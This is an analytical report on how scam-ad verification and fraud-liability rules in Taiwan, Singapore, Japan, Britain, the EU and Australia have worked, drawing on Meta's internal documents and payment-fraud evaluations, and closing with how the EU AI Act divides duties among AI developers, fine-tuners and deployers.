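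Opposition politicians complained in September that the ministry's fines averaged only NT$31,000 per case, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. That is below the legal minimum for a single fine, so they were presumably counting many ads under each penalty. They wanted clear criteria for setting fines and more use of the maximum, which is NT$100 million for serious breaches. Their criticism overlooks that if the threat of fines persuaded Meta to verify nearly all its advertisers, few unverified ads would remain for the ministry to punish, so small fines are poor evidence that the law is weak. Small fines could still weaken the law eventually, if Meta concludes that the ministry will never impose the penalties it threatened.

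The 24-hour rule seems to have had an effect too. Meta says it dealt with more than 99% of the links reported to it within the deadline, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. By contrast, when consumer groups in 13 countries reported almost 900 ads that they believed broke EU law, Meta, TikTok and Google together removed 27% of the ads and rejected or ignored 52% of the reports, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟初步认定Meta诈骗广告防控违规* (2026). Platforms have more reason to fear ignoring the police than a consumer group, and more reason to trust them, since a consumer group may be wrong about the law.

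### Why the ministry found a 96% fall and Meta found 29%

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters at the end of 2025 that stricter rules over the past year had reduced investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%.

Both results could be right because they measure different things. The ministry reported on the two kinds of scam that regulators cared about most, while Meta's figure, as Reuters described it, covers scam ads generally. If those two kinds made up a hypothetical 30% of all scam ads and fell by 96% while the rest stayed the same, scam ads overall would fall by about 29%.

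Meta also tried to isolate the effect of verification, whereas the ministry counted the effect of everything Taiwan did against scam ads. The government had built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, formed partnerships to detect scams, and opened a website for the public to report them. By July 2026, people had sent the site more than a million reports, which led to more than 500,000 removals at a cost of about NT$111 (under $4) each, according to 中央社's *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬 下架成本降至每件111元* (2026). The ministry's figure also covers a full year, long enough for investigators to follow up warnings and for scammers to give up, while Meta measured an immediate effect.

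The ministry and Meta also had different interests in the result. The ministry was reporting on its own policy. Meta's staff were calculating the cost of a measure the company was resisting, and a low estimate of the benefit would have supported that position, although the same documents describe verification as effective. Meta's figure is more useful for judging what verification does by itself, but it is a maximum, so the usual effect may be smaller.

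It makes sense that the effect was well short of 100%, because verification establishes who is paying for an ad but does not check whether the ad is honest. A criminal can pay someone to lend his name, take over a verified account, or register a company and verify that. Another analysis by Meta found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that refers to totals, verified advertisers still produced a third of it.

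Later figures suggest that many scammers kept trying. In September 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs announced that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan since March 2024. Meta removed more than 3.1 million of them between January and mid-July 2026 (蘇, 2026, *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告*). Its monthly removals were therefore about a third higher in 2026 than before. That could mean more scam ads or better detection, so removals are a poor measure of success.

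Reported ads are not much better. Taiwan's financial regulator notified Google and Meta of 20,379 ads for investment scams in the first nine months of 2026, down 38.6% from the same period in 2025. But the number rose every quarter, and the third-quarter total was about 13% higher than a year earlier. 卡優新聞網's *假投資廣告激增2萬件 名人推薦高獲利都在騙* (2026) reports that the regulator attributes the rise to a stock market boom, which gave scammers a popular subject, and to wider use of AI and web crawlers, which found more of their ads.

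### What happened to people's losses

The law was meant to protect people's savings, and the police have better data on that. The government compared reported fraud in August 2026 with August 2024, the month it opened its anti-fraud command centre. The table gives the results from 魯 (2026), *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅*, and shows how each kind of scam usually begins.

| Type of scam | Usual first contact | Change in monthly cases | Change in monthly losses |
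|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investments | Online ads | −83% | −89% |
| Fake buyers who cheat people selling things online | Messages to the seller | −84% | −84% |
| Romance scams that lead to an investment | Private messages | −40% | −46% |
| Criminals posing as police or prosecutors | Phone calls | −18% | −35% |
| Fake shops and shopping posts | Online posts and ads | +56% | +733% |
| All telephone and online fraud | Various | −43% | −71% |

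Losses to fake investments fell enormously, as one would expect if verification worked. But losses to fake buyers fell almost as much, and fake buyers don't need ads because they reply to the victim's own listing. Something other than ad verification must have reduced that fraud. Losses to people posing as police, who usually telephone their victims and so are the closest thing in the table to a comparison group, also fell by a third. If that third reflects policies that affected every kind of fraud, most of the drop in investment scams needs another explanation, and the ad rules are an obvious candidate. The similar drop in losses to fake buyers makes that argument much weaker.

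The verification duty began on January 1, 2025, and reported losses fell from NT$12.4 billion in December to NT$9.5 billion in January and NT$6.1 billion in February. Banks changed their procedures at about the same time, so verification may not explain the whole fall. 陳 cited the same fall as evidence for a new electronic system that lets banks freeze a suspect account within 10 to 30 minutes of a police alert. Bank staff were also questioning customers who were about to make suspicious transfers, and in 2024 they stopped more than NT$10 billion from reaching criminals. The government credits both the action against ads and the bank measures.

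The jump in shopping scams looks like displacement from one kind of fraud to another. Shopping scams now account for about 9% of losses, which implies that the extra money lost to them is only about 3% of the overall fall. Little of the money moved there, but many more people were affected, as cases rose by more than half. The fake shops sell pomelos, passion fruit, groceries and electronics, often under the names of real farmers and small businesses. In December 2026, the anti-fraud company Gogolook found that 48% of the scam ads it studied concerned shopping and 9.2% concerned investments, according to 鉅亨網's *#詐騙 新聞*. Gogolook sells protection against scams, and its sample may not be typical, but the pattern matches the police data.

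Taiwan also used the harshest sanction available in December 2025, when it blocked the Chinese app Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) for refusing to meet the government's security requirements. By July 2026, scam cases on the app were 80% lower than a year earlier. A drop was expected because most people could no longer open the app, and the figure leaves out any scammers who followed its users to another app.

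### Where the blocked ads went

The most important finding in Meta's Taiwan documents is that blocking an ad there can shift its spending to other countries. If a criminal aims one campaign at Taiwan, Malaysia and Canada and fails the check that Taiwan requires, Meta stops the ad in Taiwan, and its software automatically spends more of the budget in Malaysia and Canada. In March 2025, staff wrote that the revenue from blocked ads "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and added, "This would go for harm as well."

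This is unusually direct displacement, because the platform that obeys the law in one country moves the fraud to others. It also explains why verification cost Meta so little, since the company recovered much of the lost revenue elsewhere. Reuters gave no figure for the share of the harm that moved, so it is unclear how much of the 29% benefited the world and how much benefited only Taiwan and Singapore. If enough of the harm moved, Taiwan's law could cost the world more than it saved, even though Taiwanese statistics would show a large improvement.

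Meta could prevent this by applying a failed check everywhere, so that an advertiser who can't prove his identity in Taiwan can't advertise in Canada either. Taiwan has little reason to demand this, and its law covers only ads that people in Taiwan can see. Meta staff concluded that verification would move scams to other countries unless the company enforced it globally. They also prepared a note for Zuckerberg warning that countries receiving the displaced fraud might bring in their own rules. Stone said he could not determine whether Zuckerberg received the note.

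That risk led some staff to favour voluntarily verifying every advertiser, so that Meta could set its own definitions and timetable. They planned to announce the decision in the first half of 2025 but postponed it, and the company's leaders later cancelled it without recording why.

### Governments that required less

Reuters lists Singapore and Taiwan among the few places that have required advertiser verification. A 2023 law on online crime lets Singapore's government impose anti-scam measures on platforms. Police said in February 2024 that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. By the end of 2025 the government was still unhappy with Meta. It asked the company for a formal explanation and said it would extend its verification measures, some of which require facial recognition to stop people from impersonating public figures.

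People in Singapore lost S$410.6 million to scams in the first half of 2026, down from more than S$500 million a year earlier (Chua, *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*, 2026). The number of cases also fell, continuing a decline that began in 2025 (AsiaOne, *Scams remain top crime in Singapore despite continued drop in cases, losses*, 2026). These totals are weak evidence of what verification achieved, because they include scams that didn't involve ads and Singapore has also made banks responsible for some losses. Better evidence comes from 146 examples of scams that Singapore's police gave Meta in 2024. Meta staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The others, such as implausible discounts on designer clothes and promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Verifying the advertisers would not have removed these ads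 while Meta's rules allowed them.

In 2024, Japan came close to requiring platforms to verify advertisers after a flood of ads for fake investments and AI-generated celebrity endorsements. Meta learned that officials were judging its performance by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Its staff found out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, they found fewer than 100 such ads in one week and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent member of the governing party told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the requirement.

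Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because staff removed the ads from Meta's platforms as well as from the library. He added that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. The removals did help the people who would have seen those ads, but the library reflects the platforms only if the searches are a fair sample of all ads. Once Meta cleans up the searches that officials make, the results show only how thoroughly it has cleaned up those searches. Staff said the aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later used the method in other markets, including the United States, Europe, Australia and Brazil, so any count of scam ads that relies on the Ad Library may now be too low. The ministry's 96% would have the same weakness if officials got it from searches of the library, but nothing in the documents that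 Reuters described shows that Meta used the method in Taiwan.

The clean-up became part of what staff called a "playbook" for delaying verification. Under the playbook, Meta should offer regulators a voluntary scheme a year before it expected new rules, ask for time for the scheme to work, and after six months require verification only from "new and risky" advertisers. If a government insisted on verifying all advertisers, Meta should ask for an extension. Stone denied that Meta tried to stall regulators.

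Hong Kong chose a voluntary charter. In July 2025, a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that skilful negotiation had persuaded the authorities to relax rules that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. The lobbyist wrote that the final text "does not introduce new commitments or require additional product development". Google also signed, and said it did so voluntarily. Hong Kong's financial regulators told Reuters that verification was one of many ways to protect investors, and that the regulators involved in the charter had no power to require it. Because the charter required nothing new of Meta, it provides little evidence about whether voluntary schemes work.

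The United States had no federal law requiring platforms to verify ordinary advertisers when Reuters published its findings. Meta has verified political advertisers there since 2018, a step it took voluntarily after Russian advertisers posed as American activists during the 2016 election. Rob Leathern, who ran that programme, expected the company to extend it to all advertisers. After the Reuters articles appeared, two senators urged the Securities and Exchange Commission and the FTC to investigate Meta. In December 2026, the European Commission included verification among the remedies it suggested to Meta.

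### Google, and the check that asks for a licence

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. No government had required it to do so worldwide. Meta's staff thought Google's decision was changing what regulators expected of everyone. In April 2025, an internal Meta review of online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google.

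The Taiwanese police figures from July 2024, which traced nearly all fake-investment victims to Meta's ads, are consistent with this. But the two companies sell different kinds of ads. Google's best-known ads respond to searches, while Meta's reach people who weren't looking for an investment and may be better suited to scams. Besides checking identities, Google limits how widely new advertisers can show their ads. In 2025 it also blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads and suspended 24.9 million accounts, so scammers evidently still try to advertise there despite verification.

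Since 2022, Google had accepted financial ads in Taiwan only from firms authorised by the island's regulators, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. LINE said it accepted investment ads only from institutions approved by the financial regulator. In July 2024, Meta asked financial advertisers to verify their identity. The police figures therefore compare a platform that required authorisation with one that asked for proof of identity. The first did far better, although differences in the kinds of ads they sell could explain some of the gap.

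Google had introduced a similar check in Britain in 2021 for firms advertising financial services. They must show that the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has authorised them or that they qualify for an exemption. Other large platforms then promised to do the same. The retired teacher's case shows why this is a stronger test than verifying identity. The criminal had registered a real company, so he could have passed an identity check with genuine documents. To pass a check against the regulator's list of authorised firms, he would have had to impersonate one of them. The platform could have made that check in advance by searching the list.

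This kind of verification works only where advertisers need a licence. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023, more than twice the figure for all other social platforms combined. Many payment scams involve goods that never arrive, and no regulator keeps a list of people authorised to sell concert tickets.

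## What happened when banks and merchants had to bear fraud losses

People who buy fake concert tickets usually pay through a bank or card network. Lawmakers and card companies have made these firms bear fraud losses for decades, so there is more evidence from payments than from the ad market, although little of it comes from clean experiments.

### How two British banks share a refund

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending a bank transfer. Because victims ordered the transfers themselves, British banks generally did not have to refund them. Many large banks joined a voluntary refund code in 2019. In 2023 its members returned 68% of the money their customers lost to APP fraud, while most other firms returned 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

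Refunds became compulsory on October 7, 2024. The victim's bank must now repay her within five business days, up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money must cover half. The victim's bank may hold back up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was too careless, for instance by ignoring its warnings. Neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability made it hard for them to protect themselves. The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

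If the retired teacher sent £20,000 to a British account, her bank would return the money, perhaps less £100, and collect half of what it paid from the criminal's bank. The buying platform, the selling platform and the newspaper would owe nothing.

Charging the receiving bank was the larger change. A criminal needs an account to collect the money, often one belonging to a "mule" who moves stolen money for others. The receiving bank knows that account much as a buying platform knows the criminal's advertising account, but it had rarely paid anything when a scam succeeded. The rule may have weakened sending banks' incentive to prevent scams, because members of the voluntary code had generally paid refunds themselves and can now reclaim half. An even split can leave each firm with too little reason to take care. Frontier Economics nevertheless concluded that the rule mostly reinforced what sending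 banks were already doing.

### What happened to APP fraud

The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule for Britain's instant-transfer system, commissioned the evaluation. Frontier Economics compared April to December 2023 with the rule's first year, October 2024 to September 2025. It left out the nine months in between, when banks already knew the final rule and may have been preparing for it. The loss figures came from 19 firms that handle 95% of the transfers. Every firm came under the rule at the same time, so there was no comparison group.

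After allowing for the usual summer peak, monthly losses were about 21% lower than before, a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million transferred, so a drop in total transfers doesn't explain the reduction. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month but rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of small frauds such as goods that never arrived.

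These figures cover only scams that victims reported within six months, because later reports had not yet come in for the most recent cases. Those scams made up about 80% of reported losses in 2023, but the limit excluded many investment scams. Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, found that victims in 594 investment cases took an average of 18 months to report them. The evaluation therefore provides little evidence about the kind of fraud the teacher suffered. She could also lose her refund by reporting late, since the rule requires victims to tell their bank within 13 months. Refundee's clients may take longer to report than most victims, but many of them would have missed that deadline.

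UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported more APP fraud claims in 2025, which seems to contradict the evaluation because the two sources date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 total includes frauds that took place before the rule began. When Frontier Economics arranged its own data by the date of the claim and left out investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed.

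So far there is little sign that mandatory refunds have made customers stop taking care, as some critics had expected they would. One reason may be that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution and 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam. Both figures may be too low, since banks said the caution test was hard to use and some suspected more false claims than they could prove.

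### How much of the fall the rule caused

The seasonal model shows that the drop in losses is very unlikely to be chance, but it can't show what caused it. The evidence that the refund rule caused the drop comes mostly from differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to the money they handled, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none. Outgoing fraud followed a similar pattern. The five worst firms reduced it by 43% to 88%, while the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

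Interviews support the same explanation. One firm outside the voluntary code said its chief executive had ordered a review because of the expected refunds, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" that followed. It began holding risky payments and monitoring incoming money more closely, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms in the code more often said the rule had sped up work they had already planned.

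The gap between firms would probably have narrowed somewhat anyway, because a firm with an unusually bad 2023 tends to have a lower fraud rate later. But the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much fraud per pound as the best, which is too large a difference to explain by bad luck alone.

Confirmation of Payee, a service that checks whether the name a customer types matches the account, is harder to dismiss as another explanation for the pattern credited to refunds. It expanded to more firms in October 2023 and again in October 2024, the month the refund rule began. Frontier Economics points out that the largest banks had used it for years and that it already covered about 90% of transfers. But the firms that joined late were not in that group, and firms outside the voluntary code tended to have the highest fraud rates. If these were largely the same firms, the name check could explain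 part of the pattern. A law that took effect on October 30, 2024 also gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments, although a bank that has to pay for fraud has more reason to use that power.

The Payment Systems Regulator was much less cautious when it announced the results. It said that nearly 35,000 fewer scams a year were "due to the policy", although the evaluation could not separate the policy's effect from other causes. It is reasonable to think that the rule caused a good part of the fall, but nobody knows how much.

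### Why the net benefit may be close to zero

The share of APP losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Because there was less fraud to refund, the banks' total refund bill did not change, and customers received the whole £73 million saving. They got £39 million more in refunds on the scams that still happened, and avoided £34 million of losses that banks would not have refunded under the old arrangements.

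Frontier Economics estimated that banks also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on fraud prevention, claims handling and reporting, mostly on prevention. The estimate scales up answers from 17 firms, many of which found it hard to separate the cost of the rule from spending they would have made anyway. Subtracting these costs from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The calculation leaves out extra refunds because they only move losses from victims to banks.

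Fraud that moved elsewhere could cancel the benefit. Losses from APP scams sent to foreign accounts, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after being fairly stable since 2020. The table counts the full £39 million increase as an effect of the rule. It also includes an £18 million estimate for scams that victims had not yet reported, based on the assumption that they fell by the same proportion as reported scams.

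| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams reported within six months | +73 |
| Assumed fall in scams that take longer to report | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Banks' extra costs | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit | −4 to +8 |

With the £18 million included, the rule breaks even if between £35 million and £47 million of fraud moved abroad, depending on the banks' costs. The actual increase falls within that range, so the result could be slightly negative or slightly positive.

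Frontier Economics still thinks the true benefit is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule as online payments spread and criminals used AI. If so, the £73 million is too low, and some of the increase in international scams would have happened anyway. But part of the £73 million may be due to Confirmation of Payee. The figure also leaves out the distress people avoid when a scam fails, including those who would have got their money back.

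Fraud may also have shifted to payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. APP losses through them rose from an estimated £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, a figure scaled up from 13 firms that handle 56% of transfers. That increase began before the rule was final. Most banks also included these payments in the data behind the 21% fall, so subtracting the whole increase from that fall would count some of it twice.

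The costs were uneven, with one firm's annual refunds rising by £18 million while another's fell by £14 million. The worst-affected firm in the sample relative to its size faced an increase equal to 2.6% of its revenue. No firm appears to have left the market because of the rule, but a year is a short time for that to happen, and smaller firms have less money to absorb a run of large claims.

Firms also treat customers unevenly. After the rule began, individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of APP losses. Part of this variation reflects differences in record-keeping and in how many customers paid cryptocurrency exchanges. Some of it reflects the banks' decisions, since one firm rejected over a quarter of claims for customers' lack of caution, while others rejected none.

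Refunds have stayed high, but the latest figures don't show whether fraud has kept falling. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), banks returned £316 million in the rule's first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in claims they accepted as refundable. The 65% figure is lower because it counts all confirmed APP losses, including those the rule excludes. Refunds reached a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, but this total covers claims that banks closed in that quarter, so some of the scams happened earlier.

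### Rankings without liability

Since October 2023 the regulator has also published rankings of the 14 largest banking groups on APP fraud and refunds. In Shavell's example, restaurants with dirty kitchens lose customers once diners know which ones they are. The rankings gave bank customers similar information, but Frontier Economics found no clear sign in account-switching data that poor performers lost customers as a result.

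Most of the firms interviewed did not mention the rankings until prompted. They used the rankings mainly to compare themselves with competitors and sometimes to argue internally for more spending. The consumer group Which? said its articles about the rankings attracted far more readers than similar pieces, so the publicity may have worried some managers. But publicity alone seems to have changed little, unlike refunds, which changed budgets.

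A ranking influences customers only if they expect to need the information. Few people think about being tricked when they choose a bank. When the credit union's members choose where to bank, they are unlikely to compare how often chat assistants get penalty rules wrong, even if someone publishes the figures.

### The platforms that do not pay

Banks complained that the rule doesn't cover the companies through which criminals find their victims. The regulator's earlier research attributed 69% of APP cases, but only 30% of the losses, to online platforms. Phone calls and text messages accounted for 12% of cases and 31% of losses. Phone scams therefore tend to cost victims more than frauds that start on platforms, many of which are small, such as fake shops. The platform figures include private messages and marketplace listings as well as ads.

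These numbers don't prove that platforms are the cheapest place to stop fraud, since a bank's checks work however the scam began. But a bank has to decide about one customer at a time, often after a criminal has coached her for weeks. British bank staff talk of "breaking the spell" when they try to persuade a customer that her investment is a fraud. If a platform rejects the ad, no one who would have seen it needs that persuading, but the platform gets nothing for doing so under the British rule.

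Recovering the money later is rarely a substitute for preventing the fraud. Sending firms got back only 16% of the value of refundable claims, because criminals move money on quickly.

### What card fraud showed earlier

The oldest evidence on who should bear losses from payment fraud comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund her unless it could show that she was responsible. British banks usually insisted that their machines were secure, so a customer who complained must be mistaken or lying. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, investigated these disputes in the early 1990s. In 2006, he and Tyler Moore argued that British banks had spent more on security than American banks but still suffered more fraud. They attributed this to carelessness among bank staff, who knew that complaints would be dismissed.

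The two countries differed in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best. But the British arrangement also meant that information about failures was lost, because institutions that could blame the customer had no need to find out what went wrong. John Munden, a British police constable, complained about withdrawals he said he had not made, and in 1994 a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal in 1996, after the building society refused to let Anderson, his expert witness, examine its systems.

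Chip cards provide a better test of liability between firms. Magnetic-stripe cards were easy to copy, and in the United States the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a copy in a shop. From October 2015, the card networks shifted the loss to whichever side had not adopted chips. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop still read only the stripe, the shop's side paid. This resembles the rule in the earlier numerical example under which the careless party bears the whole loss. It avoids that rule's main difficulty, calculating the ideal level of care, because it only requires checking whether the terminal could read a chip.

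Visa reported that by March 2019, copied-card fraud had fallen 87% at American merchants that had adopted chips. Visa was promoting the technology, and merchants that upgraded early may have differed from the rest, but a large drop is unsurprising because chips make this kind of fraud very difficult.

Federal Reserve figures show that American in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while online and phone fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the combined total rose. Some of that increase would have come anyway because online shopping was growing, but chips don't stop a criminal from typing a stolen card number into a website.

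Britain's card companies had made a similar change in January 2005, when shops were moving to chip cards with PINs. Between 2004 and 2008, fraud on purchases made online, by phone or by post rose from about £150 million to about £330 million. Losses on copied cards fell at first but by 2008 were higher than in 2004, because criminals were using the copies in countries whose machines still accepted the magnetic stripe. Total card fraud rose from about £505 million to about £610 million.

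Since 2019, European Union law has required "strong customer authentication" for most online payments, meaning two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Regulators extended the deadline for online card payments to the end of 2020. The law places the loss on whichever side fails to support the check, much as the card networks did with chips. According to the European Central Bank, card fraud fell in 2021 to 0.028% of the value of card payments, the lowest since its records began. European regulators later found that fraud rates were about ten times higher when the merchant was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not apply.

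In each of these cases, fraud fell where the new rule applied, but some appeared where it did not. Authentication proves that the customer made the payment, so it doesn't stop scam ads that lead customers to make the payment themselves, as the retired teacher did.

### Europe's right to recover money from platforms

The EU has agreed a new Payment Services Regulation that uses payment with recourse (Council of the EU, 2026). The victim's bank will pay the refund first and, in some cases, will be able to recover the cost from the platform that hosted the fraud.

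Suppose a fake ad imitates a bank's login page, a customer types in her details and the criminal empties her account. The customer did not authorise the payment, so her bank must refund it. If the platform knew of the illegal ad and failed to remove it quickly, it would lose its hosting exemption and have to compensate the bank. The regulation also requires banks to report such content to platforms. Banks may be more persistent than a consumer group because they could recover money from a platform that ignores their reports.

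The right covers only refunds for unauthorised payments and for one kind of authorised payment, where a criminal pretends to be the victim's own bank and uses a channel that appears to belong to it, such as a faked phone number. Nobody pretended to be the teacher's bank, so she would have no automatic refund and her bank would have nothing to recover from a platform. Her bank might still have to refund her if it could not show that both banks had monitored the payment for fraud. It could then claim against the other bank, but the text doesn't extend the right to claim against platforms to such refunds.

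Platforms also avoided a broader duty. Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that negotiators discussed specific liability rules for large technology providers but settled on the recourse right instead. The regulation does not require platforms to monitor everything they host. A platform can therefore carry a fake login page until someone reports it, while the first victims' banks cover the losses. In the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, its lead negotiator, René Repasi, calls the platform provision "a win for the Parliament".

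Another article of the regulation may do more against fake investments. Very large platforms and search engines will have to ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for proof of authorisation and refuse those who provide none. They must also make "best efforts" to check the information where software can do so proportionately. Google already checks advertisers' licences in Taiwan and Britain. However, the regulation makes the advertiser alone responsible for the accuracy of what it submits, and the duty does not apply to smaller platforms.

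None of this is law yet. The member states approved the text by 27 votes to 0 on October 29 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on December 1, and the final vote is due on December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication, and most of it will apply 21 months after that. Even if it is published immediately after the vote, banks will have no claim under it before autumn 2028.

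### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns fraud losses in a fixed order rather than splitting them between firms. It gives banks and telecoms companies short lists of duties. For example, banks must delay risky actions for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token, and telecoms companies must filter text messages that contain known malicious links. If the bank broke one of its duties, it pays the whole loss. If the bank complied but the telecoms company did not, the telecoms company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss but can still use other complaint procedures.

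Like the chip-card rule, the framework replaces a debate about reasonable care with a checklist. That makes claims easier to decide, but it gives firms little reason to do anything beyond the list. A telecoms company pays nothing if the bank has also failed to meet its duties. The framework covers only phishing, in which a criminal poses as a legitimate organisation, tricks someone into revealing login details and uses them to take the money. It leaves out people who chose to send a payment, as the teacher did, and it doesn't require online platforms to pay.

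Singapore's scam losses have fallen, but its rules on advertiser verification could explain the fall as well as this framework could. No evaluation comparable to Britain's seems to exist, so there is no way to tell how often a firm has paid because it broke a listed duty.

Australia made the widest group of firms potentially liable for scam losses. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, can apply to banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms at the same time. Each must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and fines can exceed A$50 million. A victim can seek compensation from a firm that failed in its duties. If several firms did, an independent complaints body can divide the loss among them. The government rejected automatic refunds on the British model, so a victim has no claim under the framework if every firm took reasonable steps.

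This extends fault liability to the whole chain. Unlike the British and Singaporean rules, it could make the platform that sold a scam ad liable as well as the bank that sent the money. But it again requires deciding what each firm should have done, and a victim may wait while three large companies argue about it. The government planned to start with social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging, so the ad beside the teacher's newspaper article would probably not be covered at first.

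Australia has no results yet. The duties bind an industry only after the government designates it, and each industry also gets a detailed code. Reported scam losses had fallen substantially before the law passed, after the government opened a national anti-scam centre in 2023 and banks tightened their checks, so a further fall will be hard to attribute to the new liability.

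## How law and contracts divide responsibility for AI products

Like Australia's scam rules, the European Union's AI Act places duties on several firms in the same supply chain, and regulators can fine a firm that breaks them. Other laws cover compensation in Europe. In the United States, most of the rules on responsibility so far come from courts and state legislatures. Contracts then determine how much of the cost one firm can pass to another.

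### What the AI Act asks of each firm

The EU AI Act calls a foundation model developer a "provider of a general-purpose AI model". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

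These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. Most of the duties concern information. The developer has to tell the fine-tuner what the model does badly, but for an ordinary model the Act does not require the developer to prevent a wrong answer about savings accounts.

The fine-tuner is the "provider" of the finished AI system because it sells the assistant under its own name. A provider's duties are heavy only if the system is high-risk, a category that includes tools for screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces part of the list. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, and afterwards must correct any faults.

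The deployer of a high-risk system has fewer duties than the provider, and the European Commission's *Article 26* lists them. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and keep the system's automatic records for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the regulator. It must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

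If the credit union is in Ireland, the EU AI Act applies. An assistant that answers questions about savings accounts is not on the Act's high-risk list. The fine-tuner has to design it so that members know they are talking to a machine, but the Act does not require anyone to check what it tells them about penalties. If the credit union used the assistant to score loan applications, the heavier duties for high-risk systems would apply.

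### What the 2026 amendments postponed

Those heavier duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. For safety components in products such as medical devices, they now begin on August 2, 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the reasons for the delay were late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

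The delay also covers the rules on deployers and on firms that change someone else's system, so for the next year the Act's main duties in force fall on foundation model developers. This is the opposite of the arrangement that backfired in Laufer and colleagues' model, where the regulator set a weak standard for the fine-tuner alone. But the developers' current duties mostly require documentation, so they set a minimum safety standard only for the most powerful models.

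A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. That rewards firms for launching early and gives them a reason to put off a redesign, including one that would make the system safer.

*EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, says that the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI was not delayed. Under the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. The ad market's registries, by contrast, let sellers keep their names confidential.

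### When a firm that changes a system becomes its provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm in the middle or at the end of the chain takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help the new provider by handing over documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing.

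The original provider has no duty to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Under the Commission's draft guidance on classification, as Mayer Brown summarises it, a provider that markets a system for general use without excluding high-risk uses would be treated as intending them, and would have to meet the high-risk requirements itself. One line in the terms of use could therefore relieve a developer of both the duty to help and the high-risk requirements. A credit union that ignored that line would have all the provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to meet them.

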